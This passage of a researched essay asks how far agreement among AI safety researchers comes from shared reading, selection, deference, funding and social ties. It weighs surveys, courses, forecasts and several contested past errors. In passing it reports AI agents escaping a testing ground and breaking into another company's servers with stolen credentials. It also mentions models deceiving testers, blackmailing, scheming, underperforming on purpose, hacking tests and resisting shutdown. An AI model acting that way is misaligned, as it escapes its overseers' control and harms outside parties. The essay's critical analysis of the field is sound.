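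This is weak evidence that reading has no effect. Only 87 people got past the passages, or about 22 for each one. Using only the final ratings, the ratings for two passages would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to stand out from chance. Comparing each person's ratings before and after reading is more sensitive, but a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is still a poor substitute for a course that lasts weeks.

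Studies of other audiences have found clearer effects. In a pilot, Wilson gave 100 people short explanations of AI risk and reports in *Effective AI Outreach* that they became more concerned and more supportive of regulation. Wilson advocates a mass movement for AI safety and ran the pilot partly to learn which messages work best.

The audience at the Harvard event of March 2026, who arrived with such high estimates of risk, gave their estimates again afterwards. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took audience questions. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose by about six points, to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised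 their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rose by 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those with a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

All the groups started with similar estimates, so the experts had as much room to rise as anyone. The arguments therefore seem to have the most effect on people who haven't heard them before. But if an hour of argument adds 12 points to a newcomer's estimate, people who had already read a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. Perhaps the effect wears off, or perhaps newcomers who attend a talk about extinction are unusually worried to begin with. The event had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, so the figures cannot settle the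 question.

In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Most had not sought out AI safety as a subject, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented the standard arguments and asked what they thought. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, according to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*.

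*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* adds that 82 of the 86 people whom Gates contacted again replied, so enthusiasts cannot have dominated the follow-up. Of the researchers, 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work, though none of these had expressed interest in alignment research at the time of the interview. The results suggest that the arguments can affect people who did not choose to hear them. But the researchers assessed the effect on themselves, and a "lasting effect" could mean a new worry or a better-developed objection.

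### What introductory courses change

Courses could measure the effect of reading directly by asking participants for their views on the first and last day, but the available before-and-after figures mostly concern careers. The organisers of the 2022 round of Ngo's course accepted 342 of 450 applicants. Of those accepted, 18 already worked on AI safety, judging by their applications. In 2024 the organisers looked up the participants online, surveyed them, and counted 123 who worked on AI safety more or less full time.

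Of the additional 105 people who moved into the field, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in it, so the course helped about four in five do something they already hoped to do. The other 20 had not expressed this interest, and the organisers think most of them would not have entered AI safety without the course. The organisers gave no figures for the 108 applicants they turned down, which would have shown how many people enter the field without the course.

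This looks like strong evidence that the course attracted people who already agreed rather than converting them, but an earlier text might have persuaded them. People who apply for a course on AI alignment have usually heard of the subject somewhere, and many may have formed their plans after reading a forum post or a book.

A course may also affect how people think about the risk more than whether they believe in it. One participant wrote that the readings had given them the vocabulary, the main threat scenarios and the rough approaches to the problem, and let them fit new facts into existing categories. The participant also felt better able to tell when prominent people disagreed. A survey about probabilities would miss this change in framing. The organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of short research competitions, did ask about attitudes before and after two of their events, but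 they offered the results only privately.

### When sceptics do the reading

If the texts were persuasive enough to explain the agreement on their own, sceptics who studied the arguments should tend to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 89 experts forecast a range of threats to humanity in four stages. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

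According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's designers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups to shared estimates, but this did not happen. Even the middle 90% of answers on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from practically zero to 37%.

The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, more than three times the length of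 BlueDot's strategy course, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that participants' views barely changed. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to outside events, saying that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

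Misunderstanding probably does not explain the deadlock, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explain little of it. Participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Based on participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

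The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Asking the same sceptics again would show whether events like this have changed their estimates.

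Their deeper differences were over what to assume before looking at any particular argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This suggests how selection could work in AI safety. Much of the case in the founding texts consists of such arguments, so people who trust them are more likely to be convinced and to stay. They would then share a habit of judgement that they hadn't learned from a syllabus, along with any errors it produces.

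The collaboration is a poor guide to what happens to undecided students, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose people who already disagreed strongly and are probably among the hardest to persuade. It is also not unusual for experts to keep their positions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that among scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in other subjects, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

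### Whose views people borrow

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about which people they deferred to most, second most and third most on when advanced AI would arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose essay BlueDot later made required reading. Both answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, along with Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

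The organisers thought some of these people's views depended on similar assumptions, so they also counted Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as one cluster. If the errors of any two of them correlated at 0.8, someone who named all three would be consulting the equivalent of about 1.2 independent forecasters.

The survey offers some evidence that people in the community take their forecast dates from a few people, but it cannot show how common this is. Anyone could answer, and respondents did not say how much weight they gave each person. One reader suspected that respondents overstated their independence, since it is uncomfortable to admit having no view of one's own, even anonymously. Respondents may also have differed on what counts as deference. After spending a weekend reading a long report by Cotra, one person might call accepting its conclusion an independent impression, while another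 might call it deference. Another reader suspected that some of the people named less often in the results deferred to those named more often.

A better test would follow the same people over time. If Cotra announced a new date without a new argument, and respondents' dates then moved in the same direction, deference would be the most likely cause. Participants in the adversarial collaboration expected a similar effect on themselves. For both groups, one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared, but a wish to agree with colleagues would produce the same result.

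### The dispute over the Summit survey

Selection, reading and deference are hard to separate even at a single event. After the Centre for Effective Altruism published the results of its survey for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit complained of an echo chamber. Kulveit said the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to one cluster of opinion, told them to read memos by some of its most central members, then polled them and presented the results as agreement among the field's leaders. Several widely read memos argued for more work on takeovers by people who use AI, the priority with the clearest support in the poll.

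Someone replying on the organisers' behalf conceded some of this. The event selected for people who care about existential risk, its agenda included talks on such takeovers, and some people had answered after reading the agenda and the memos. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the beginning, and soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes instead. Memos about the dangers of AI that does what its users want received many votes, while some that the organisers had highlighted received fewer. The person replying also said that many attendees had probably completed the survey before they looked at the memos or saw the full agenda, but did not have complete data.

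The votes don't show whether the reading caused the agreement, because attendees may have voted for memos that had just persuaded them or for memos they already agreed with. The organisers could learn more by comparing answers that arrived before the memos with answers that arrived afterwards. If the later answers were more favourable to the memos' priorities, the reading probably had some effect.

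That comparison would not address the other half of Kulveit's complaint. Someone from the same cluster could have heard the arguments from the same colleagues months before answering on the first day. Another participant proposed checking whether the Summit had invited the strongest critics of the consensus in each camp, such as MIRI or PauseAI, and guessed that it would get a middling score.

### Money, friends and places

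A community can also reward some views without anyone trying to persuade others. Transformer's article on insularity describes several ways this could happen in AI safety. American government agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations depend on donors who worry about advanced AI, many of them close to effective altruism. A small circle of these donors also funds MATS and ARENA, which train new researchers. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and has hired people from leading AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. In the San Francisco Bay Area, one of the field's two main centres along with London, researchers often have close friends or partners at other AI organisations. Someone there who stops believing that advanced AI is dangerous may risk losing friends as well as a grant.

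The way researchers publish also makes their earliest critics likely to share their assumptions. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow for work on the newest models. Many researchers therefore post their papers online before any review, and some publish first on LessWrong. Academics' suspicion of alignment researchers has also helped to keep the two groups apart. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared it to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

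The article's clearest example of fashion is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts. Hendrycks called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers around them. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more practical explanation for why academics joined in: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." This suggests that money and prestige influence which topics researchers study. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous researchers think AI is, since they can join a popular project whatever they think of the risk.

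Employers also don't all reward the same view. Donors who fear AI may favour applicants who fear it too, but AI companies have commercial reasons to prefer good news. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that in October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote that the company's messages about their dismissal may have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". According to Scripps News, OpenAI told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

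Several safety staff at AI companies have publicly given high estimates of risk, including Hubinger at Anthropic and Williams at OpenAI. If employers' interests determined people's views, we would expect these estimates to be low. The staff may still have got their views from friends and earlier funders, or the companies may hire people for safety work who are already worried. Transformer's interviews show that these pressures exist, but not how many people have changed their views because of them.

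AI assistants are a newer source that researchers share. To choose the statements for the survey, Field had Anthropic's model Claude extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews. The Summit's organisers had Claude write most of their report, then checked its claims by hand. If a model tends to omit a certain kind of objection, that objection could be missing from both projects, even though different people ran them. Models' opinions are also much more alike than those of AI safety researchers, as the models' nearly uniform estimates of extinction risk suggest. The two projects are evidence that researchers use the same assistant to handle one another's opinions, but they don't show that it has changed what researchers believe.

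### Could people have reached the same view separately?

Some of the field's beliefs are common among people who have not read its standard texts. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the field's name for the argument behind that belief. So at least 14% of respondents accepted the conclusion while having at most heard the name. They could have worked it out themselves, or they could have met the idea in a newspaper or a film.

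The adversarial collaboration offers a stronger case. Its sceptics were mostly forecasters with no professional stake in AI safety, and they resisted the field's main conclusion through weeks of argument. Yet they gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned participants gave 88%. The two groups were also fairly close on the risks over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

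The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. People with different training and different friends also believe that very capable AI is coming and could go badly, so separate reasoning is a plausible explanation for that belief. It is less plausible as the whole explanation for the belief that this will happen within a few decades, because the field's insiders agree with one another about that much more than with outsiders who have studied the same arguments.

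## Has the field made mistakes that came from shared assumptions?

Critics cite five cases in which people in AI safety may have made the same mistake: a confusion about sudden jumps in AI's abilities, the picture of advanced AI as a machine with one goal, forecasts that put AGI too late, a rush into one kind of research, and experiments that may exaggerate how much AI models scheme. A case supports the worry about reading lists only if many people shared the assumption and learned it from common texts. It also matters whether people in the field corrected the mistake themselves, since shared training does less harm if they catch their own errors.

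### What people in the field call mistakes

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the non-profit FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024, and reported the results in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). McLean asked whether the field had made any big mistakes. Nine experts thought it had relied too much on abstract arguments, mainly those in Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Eight called the field too insular, and four said its members think too little for themselves.

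Some experts who considered the field insular said it had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, although both communities want independent audits and safety tests before release. Others wanted more contact with universities, or less jargon. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, argued that technical researchers treat "human values" as a list everyone can agree on, whereas social scientists think norms arise from the way people interact. If she is right, technical researchers share an error that they would not find by rereading the canon more carefully.

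Alex Turner complained about "hero worship" of a few leaders, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realising it. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that AI safety now has major influence on policy, so a mistake by a handful of people could have effects far outside the field.

Three experts said that most people in AI safety had long shared another assumption, that public campaigning and legislation were hopeless and only a technical solution could help. Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of government among rationalists. One reader of the interviews replied that the technical focus may have been sensible, because the early members had little talent for politics and would probably have failed at it. Views in the field seem to have changed since then, as advocacy and policy were among the favourites for extra investment at the 2026 Summit.

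McLean's numbers are minimums because the experts were not all asked about every complaint. The 13 who did not mention a lack of independent thought may also have seen it as a problem. McLean chose people partly for their variety of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach. Several experts criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available. Evan Hubinger defended its theoretical work, saying that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on then. But Hubinger thought some experiments could have started earlier, such as attacks on Go-playing programs, which researchers could have tried soon after a strong public one appeared in 2017.

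### Two jumps treated as one

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, argued that the classic case for AI risk conflated two claims. *Sudden emergence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, explains Garfinkel's terms. "Sudden emergence" means that AI systems have little effect on the world until someone builds an extremely capable one, while "explosive aftermath" means that the rapid change comes after AGI exists. People had used the phrase "hard takeoff" for both.

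An argument that AGI would quickly improve itself is not a reason to expect AGI to arrive suddenly. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 and AI far surpasses people six months later. AI might have been a curiosity until 2039, or it might have been taking over one kind of work after another for 20 years. Progress after AGI is explosive in both cases, but AGI emerges suddenly only in the first. In the second, governments and researchers would have had two decades to study and regulate increasingly capable systems.

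The confusion was in texts that most newcomers read, but not everyone expected a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the opposing view to the economist Robin Hanson, who was already arguing for gradual change in 2008, six years before *Superintelligence*. Christiano revived and extended those arguments in 2018. AI Impacts then reviewed the question in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It found that technologies rarely advance by more than ten years' worth of progress in one step, and that the arguments for treating AGI as an exception were "uncompelling, but not decisively so". In July 2020, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a long interview that goes through Bostrom's argument and Garfinkel's objections to it.

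All these critics worked in the field or had argued with its founders for years. Insiders can therefore find a flaw in the canon, but they can be slow to do so. Hanson raised his objection before many of the field's members had joined, yet the distinction between the two jumps had no clear name until Garfinkel gave it one.

Events since then count against sudden emergence. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a smooth increase in AI's abilities over a decade, and says that some of the best engineers he has met now leave almost all their coding to AI. AI became important to the economy before it could do most human work. Explosive progress could still follow. Amodei says AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and may be only a year or two from building its successor without human help. Four of McLean's experts thought a very fast takeoff likely, and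 one thought it unlikely.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* supports the view that the classic arguments needed repair rather than replacement. It distinguishes progress that jumps from progress that is fast but continuous, and defends part of the older case on that basis. It is also unclear how much harm the confusion between the two did. In one online exchange, a participant called sudden emergence one of the biggest sources of disagreement about how pessimistic to be. Another replied that even tripling everyone's confidence in it should change what people do by no more than about 10%.

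### A machine with one goal

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains the danger of AI largely through expected utility maximisation. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a value, works out how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and takes the action with the highest average value. Yudkowsky had relied on the same idea in the Sequences, according to *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*. The essay's writer had absorbed the general worry about AI before reading Bostrom, and was surprised by how much of it depended on one specific model of how AI would work. Of the five cases, this has the clearest link to common texts.

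*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) sets out the argument that followed from this model. A very intelligent AI could have any goal. If we treat its goal as a random draw from all possible goals, that goal will probably be incompatible with human survival. Even a harmless goal would give the AI reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off.

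Salib and Goldstein think language models have weakened each step. These models learned by imitating human writing, so their goals are more like a person's than like goals drawn at random. They also reason very well without seeming to maximise anything. Amodei similarly writes that the pessimistic case assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text.

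In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a straw man and quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that an AI wanting paperclips, staples and giant clocks has the same reasons to seize resources as one that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky says writers used a single goal to make the example easier to follow. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for almost any set of goals. He expects AI's humanlike complexity to fade as it becomes more capable, much as experts in a narrow subject come to perform nearly perfectly.

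A reading list can spread a mistake that its writers didn't make. If Yudkowsky is right, the texts simplified the argument but weren't wrong. But the head of a leading AI company appears to have mistaken the simplification for the argument itself, and so did some people who learned it from the canon.

The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers can measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error in the same way that statisticians split a forecaster's:

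error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter when it repeats the same task. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. A model whose answers average 3 with a variance of 1 has an error of 10 (3² + 1), of which variance contributes 10%. A model whose answers average 1 with a variance of 4 has a smaller error of 5 (1² + 4), but it is less coherent by this measure because variance contributes 80% of that error.

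Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming and tests of attitudes that matter for safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from inconsistency, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

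*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from February 2026, objected that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with danger. A model that rarely makes mistakes could still score as highly incoherent if those mistakes were random, while a rock would score as perfectly coherent. The critique also pointed out that larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. Someone replying for the paper agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligence.

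So the measurements do not settle the dispute, and they come from models released in 2025 or earlier. AI may also become more like the machine in the old texts. Companies want agents that can pursue a task for days, and Amodei himself says that models' long-term coherence increases as they become more capable. Salib and Goldstein warn that developers now train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, which is closer to how superhuman chess and Go programs were trained than to imitation.

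People in the field had already questioned the assumption. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* observes that perfect utility maximisation requires too much computation for any physical system. Real agents therefore fall somewhere between a thermostat and a perfect maximiser, and how close AI will get to the latter is an open question. But language models probably did more than any essay to change people's minds, and they may have created a new shared assumption. Daniel Filan told McLean that many people used to expect the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because that was the breakthrough of the day, and that they might be making the same mistake about language models.

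### Forecasts built on one report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report forecasting when advanced AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation developers would need to train an AI with roughly human abilities, using biological quantities such as the computing power of the brain as guides. She then projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much companies would spend, to find when the necessary computation would become affordable. The report put AGI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s.

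Many people relied on Cotra's forecast. In the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone with inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy recalled that the organisation's median AI timeline in about 2020 was roughly 30 years, but denied that it had set out to promote that figure. In a 2022 survey of whom people deferred to on AI timelines, respondents named Cotra more often than anyone except themselves.

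The date now looks much too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. Its retrospective, as quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, puts that progress at 200% a year, compared with 30% in Cotra's report. Over five years, better algorithms would make a computer 3.7 times as useful for training AI at the 30% rate and 243 times as useful at the 200% rate.

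The 30% came mainly from one paper, which had measured progress on an older and easier task. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold depending on how hard the task is. Anyone who accepted Cotra's date also accepted the 30%, even if they had never heard of the paper behind it.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part of a forecast like Bio Anchors is estimating how much computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong, so it helped little that the rest of the model worked. The essay sides with Yudkowsky, who had objected to the method.

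People could use the shared model and still reach a different conclusion. One forecaster recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replacing each number with a more plausible one, and arriving at a median of about 2030. Readers who checked the inputs could therefore learn from the report without adopting its error, unlike those who remembered only the date.

Cotra later moved the median from 2050 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people in the debate now give dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that forecasts made that January about software engineering already felt much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so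 useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. They may have moved together because they responded to the same news, but they also shared a tool. The AI Futures Project's original model depended on METR's measurements of "time horizon", which is the time a human expert needs for a task that AI can only just complete. Cotra's report helped introduce that concept to the field, and Cotra now works at METR. If METR's tests misrepresent progress, many forecasts could again be wrong for the same reason.

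Insiders and events together corrected the report. Its error made people in AI safety expect AGI later than now seems likely, so in this case groupthink did not make the field more alarmed.

### The rush into interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability was among the research directions that most excited McLean's experts, but Hendrycks called its surge in popularity misguided. Transformer reports a different complaint from researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle language. They are frustrated with newcomers who ignore the field's usual conferences and journals and then "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

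Newcomers who reinvent a method because they haven't read the earlier work waste time, and they may also miss what earlier researchers learned about its weaknesses. Anyone who relied on a syllabus made up mostly of recent work by people in AI safety would run the same risk.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. DeepMind's safety team is one of the field's largest, so an insider again helped correct the imbalance, if there was one. The decision does not prove that the earlier investment was a mistake, because a team can only learn that a method is less useful than it hoped by trying it. DeepMind also did not abandon the subject entirely.

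There is also a good argument for studying the inside of models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as AI becomes more capable, because a system with bad goals may behave well when that is useful to it. Behavioural tests alone could not tell such a system from an aligned one. This is a reason for some people to do interpretability research, but it does not show how many should. Hendrycks's criticism is about the proportion of researchers who do this work and whether they chose it on its merits.

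The interpretability case has only a weak connection to shared texts, compared with the dispute over goals. The accounts of how interpretability became popular mention funders, advisers and the prestige of one company. A different reading list would probably have had little effect on any of these.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

In the 1970s, several research teams taught apes to use signs and reported that the animals had begun to learn language. Critics later argued that the apes were often copying their trainers or responding to their cues, and that the researchers had seen what they hoped to see. A 2025 paper warned that research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, could repeat this failure. The paper, as quoted in Transformer, argues that people worried about AI may naturally "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". It adds that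 a small, overlapping group of people in a tight-knit community writes most of the studies that report such behaviour.

Errors could become correlated in this way even if every experiment were separate. Suppose five teams each stage a situation in which a model can blackmail an engineer. If all five were trained to expect scheming, they may choose similar situations and read similar motives into the results, so five positive findings would provide little more evidence than one. The paper identifies this kind of danger, but that doesn't show that any particular finding is false. Its writers agree that scheming would be serious, and Sigal Samuel explained in Vox that they want more rigour because they take the risk seriously.

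The apes did make signs, but people drew the wrong conclusions from them. This suggests being careful about inferring why AI models behave as they do, because the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence of what they do. Models have behaved deceptively in tests, or performed worse than they could. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* mentions several studies of this, but says only that the models did so "arguably" to avoid modification or oversight.

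Events outside planned tests partly answer the charge of over-interpretation. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into another company's servers. The incident shows that AI agents can cross boundaries their developers set, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a sympathetic researcher's interpretation of a hint in the agents' reasoning. It doesn't show whether the agents were pursuing a lasting goal of their own or had only carried a task too far.

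### What the field expected correctly

People in AI safety also shared expectations that others dismissed but events have supported. Salib and Goldstein, who criticise the classic arguments, note that the field's founders took very capable AI seriously when many people regarded it as science fiction and the best machine learning systems did things like rank search results. Cotra's report was wrong about the date, but Astral Codex Ten credits it with anticipating the current boom and the discovery that larger models trained with more computing power keep getting better. Astral Codex Ten adds that the report was usually right where other people at the time challenged its assumptions.

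More recent forecasts have also done fairly well. FutureSearch, whose own forecasts were more conservative than those in *AI 2027*, wrote a year later that parts of that scenario had started to come true. In March 2026, Cotra regretted having expected too little progress.

The field also correctly expected that AI would deceive people and exploit weaknesses in its tests. One reader of McLean's interviews dismissed the existing evidence for misalignment as "shaky at best", and said that language models understand and obey commands and social norms. Amodei, who rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable, now lists deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating by hacking test software among the behaviours researchers have seen in AI systems. He also reports misaligned behaviour in tests of Anthropic's own models.

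A correct prediction can come from a faulty argument. The founding texts predicted that AI would be deceptive, on the grounds that deception would help it achieve almost any goal. Bernardi suggested to McLean that if AI does seek power, it may have learned to do so from people. Amodei suggests that models could pick up rebellious behaviour from science fiction. If they are right, the field predicted the behaviour correctly but misunderstood its cause, and a remedy based on the old explanation might fail. For example, developers might remove any incentive to seek power from a model's training tasks but leave examples of power-seeking in the text it learned from.

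Critics and defenders have each chosen the cases that suit them. Nobody has published a full list of what people in AI safety expected in, say, 2015, showing which predictions came true and what outsiders expected at the time. Counting the people who predicted correctly would not help, because the successes are as correlated as the failures. If a thousand people expected AI to deceive its testers because they had all read the same argument, their being right is evidence for that argument, not a thousand separate demonstrations of good judgement.

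## What does a common training give the field?

Established sciences train their students on much the same material, and defenders of shared reading think a young field should too. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a well-known explanation of why such training works. In "The Essential Tension", a paper he presented at a 1959 conference in Utah on identifying scientific talent, he argued that scientists need a strong commitment to a tradition as well as "divergent thinking". According to *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, the usual view at the conference was that creative scientists clear their minds of prejudice and cultivate divergent thinking.

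Kuhn observed that science students learn mostly from textbooks that teach them to solve standard problems in an accepted way. They rarely study rejected theories. This training is narrow, but people who agree on the basics can stop arguing about them and work on more detailed problems. They also know exactly what to expect, so they notice when a result doesn't fit. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers had all learned to calculate orbits from Newton's laws, and they found that Mercury's orbit drifted from the prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Only people who had mastered Newton's theory could have found this discrepancy, which Einstein's theory of gravity later explained. Kuhn contrasted this kind of science with the study of light before Newton, when several schools competed and each writer had to start again from the foundations.

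Philosophers such as Karl Popper and Paul Feyerabend objected that an education like this would make scientists dogmatic. Kuhn's history also gives AI safety less support than it seems to. Physicists adopted common textbooks after Newton's work had proved more successful than its rivals, whereas AI safety acquired its common reading before it had any comparable success. Physics textbooks also include exercises with known answers, which show students what they have misunderstood. Much of the reading in AI safety consists of arguments instead, so a student who accepts a bad argument about superintelligence may never find out.

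Common training did not protect physicists from shared errors either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists widely believed in it until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. The mistake did little harm, but alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct themselves, because a company could release a dangerous AI before anybody finds the error.

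*Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) adds that Kuhn's argument assumes individual scientists work within isolated disciplines. But Kuhn noted that, strictly speaking, the professional group must be both traditionalist and iconoclast, not each scientist. A field could therefore train most of its members in one tradition and still have some who question it.

### What people lose without shared concepts

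The forum member who complained in 2020 about required reading conceded that most fields do well by building on earlier work. The member wrote that nobody takes seriously a biologist who quotes Lamarck, and that people who derive their own physics from first principles are usually cranks. The member then listed three drawbacks of letting people skip the canon.

Researchers without a common training can spend a lot of time working out ideas that others have already published, as some newcomers to interpretability have reportedly done.

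A common training also saves researchers time, because outsiders' objections are seldom new. Newcomers to the idea of dangerous AI often ask why people couldn't just unplug it. The question is reasonable, but spending half an hour on it with each of the 400 people on BlueDot's first AI safety course would take a researcher 200 hours, or five working weeks. A standard answer needs to be written only once, and readers who still disagree can explain what is wrong with it.

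Finally, people without shared concepts find it hard to talk to one another. For example, when "hard takeoff" had two meanings, two people could argue about whether one was likely while agreeing about everything that would happen. Anyone who knew Garfinkel's separate names for the two ideas could avoid that argument. But the example also counts against common training, because the texts that newcomers shared had helped to spread the confusion.

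The forum member acknowledged all three drawbacks but thought they were worth accepting in AI safety because the field was so new and had so few testable facts.

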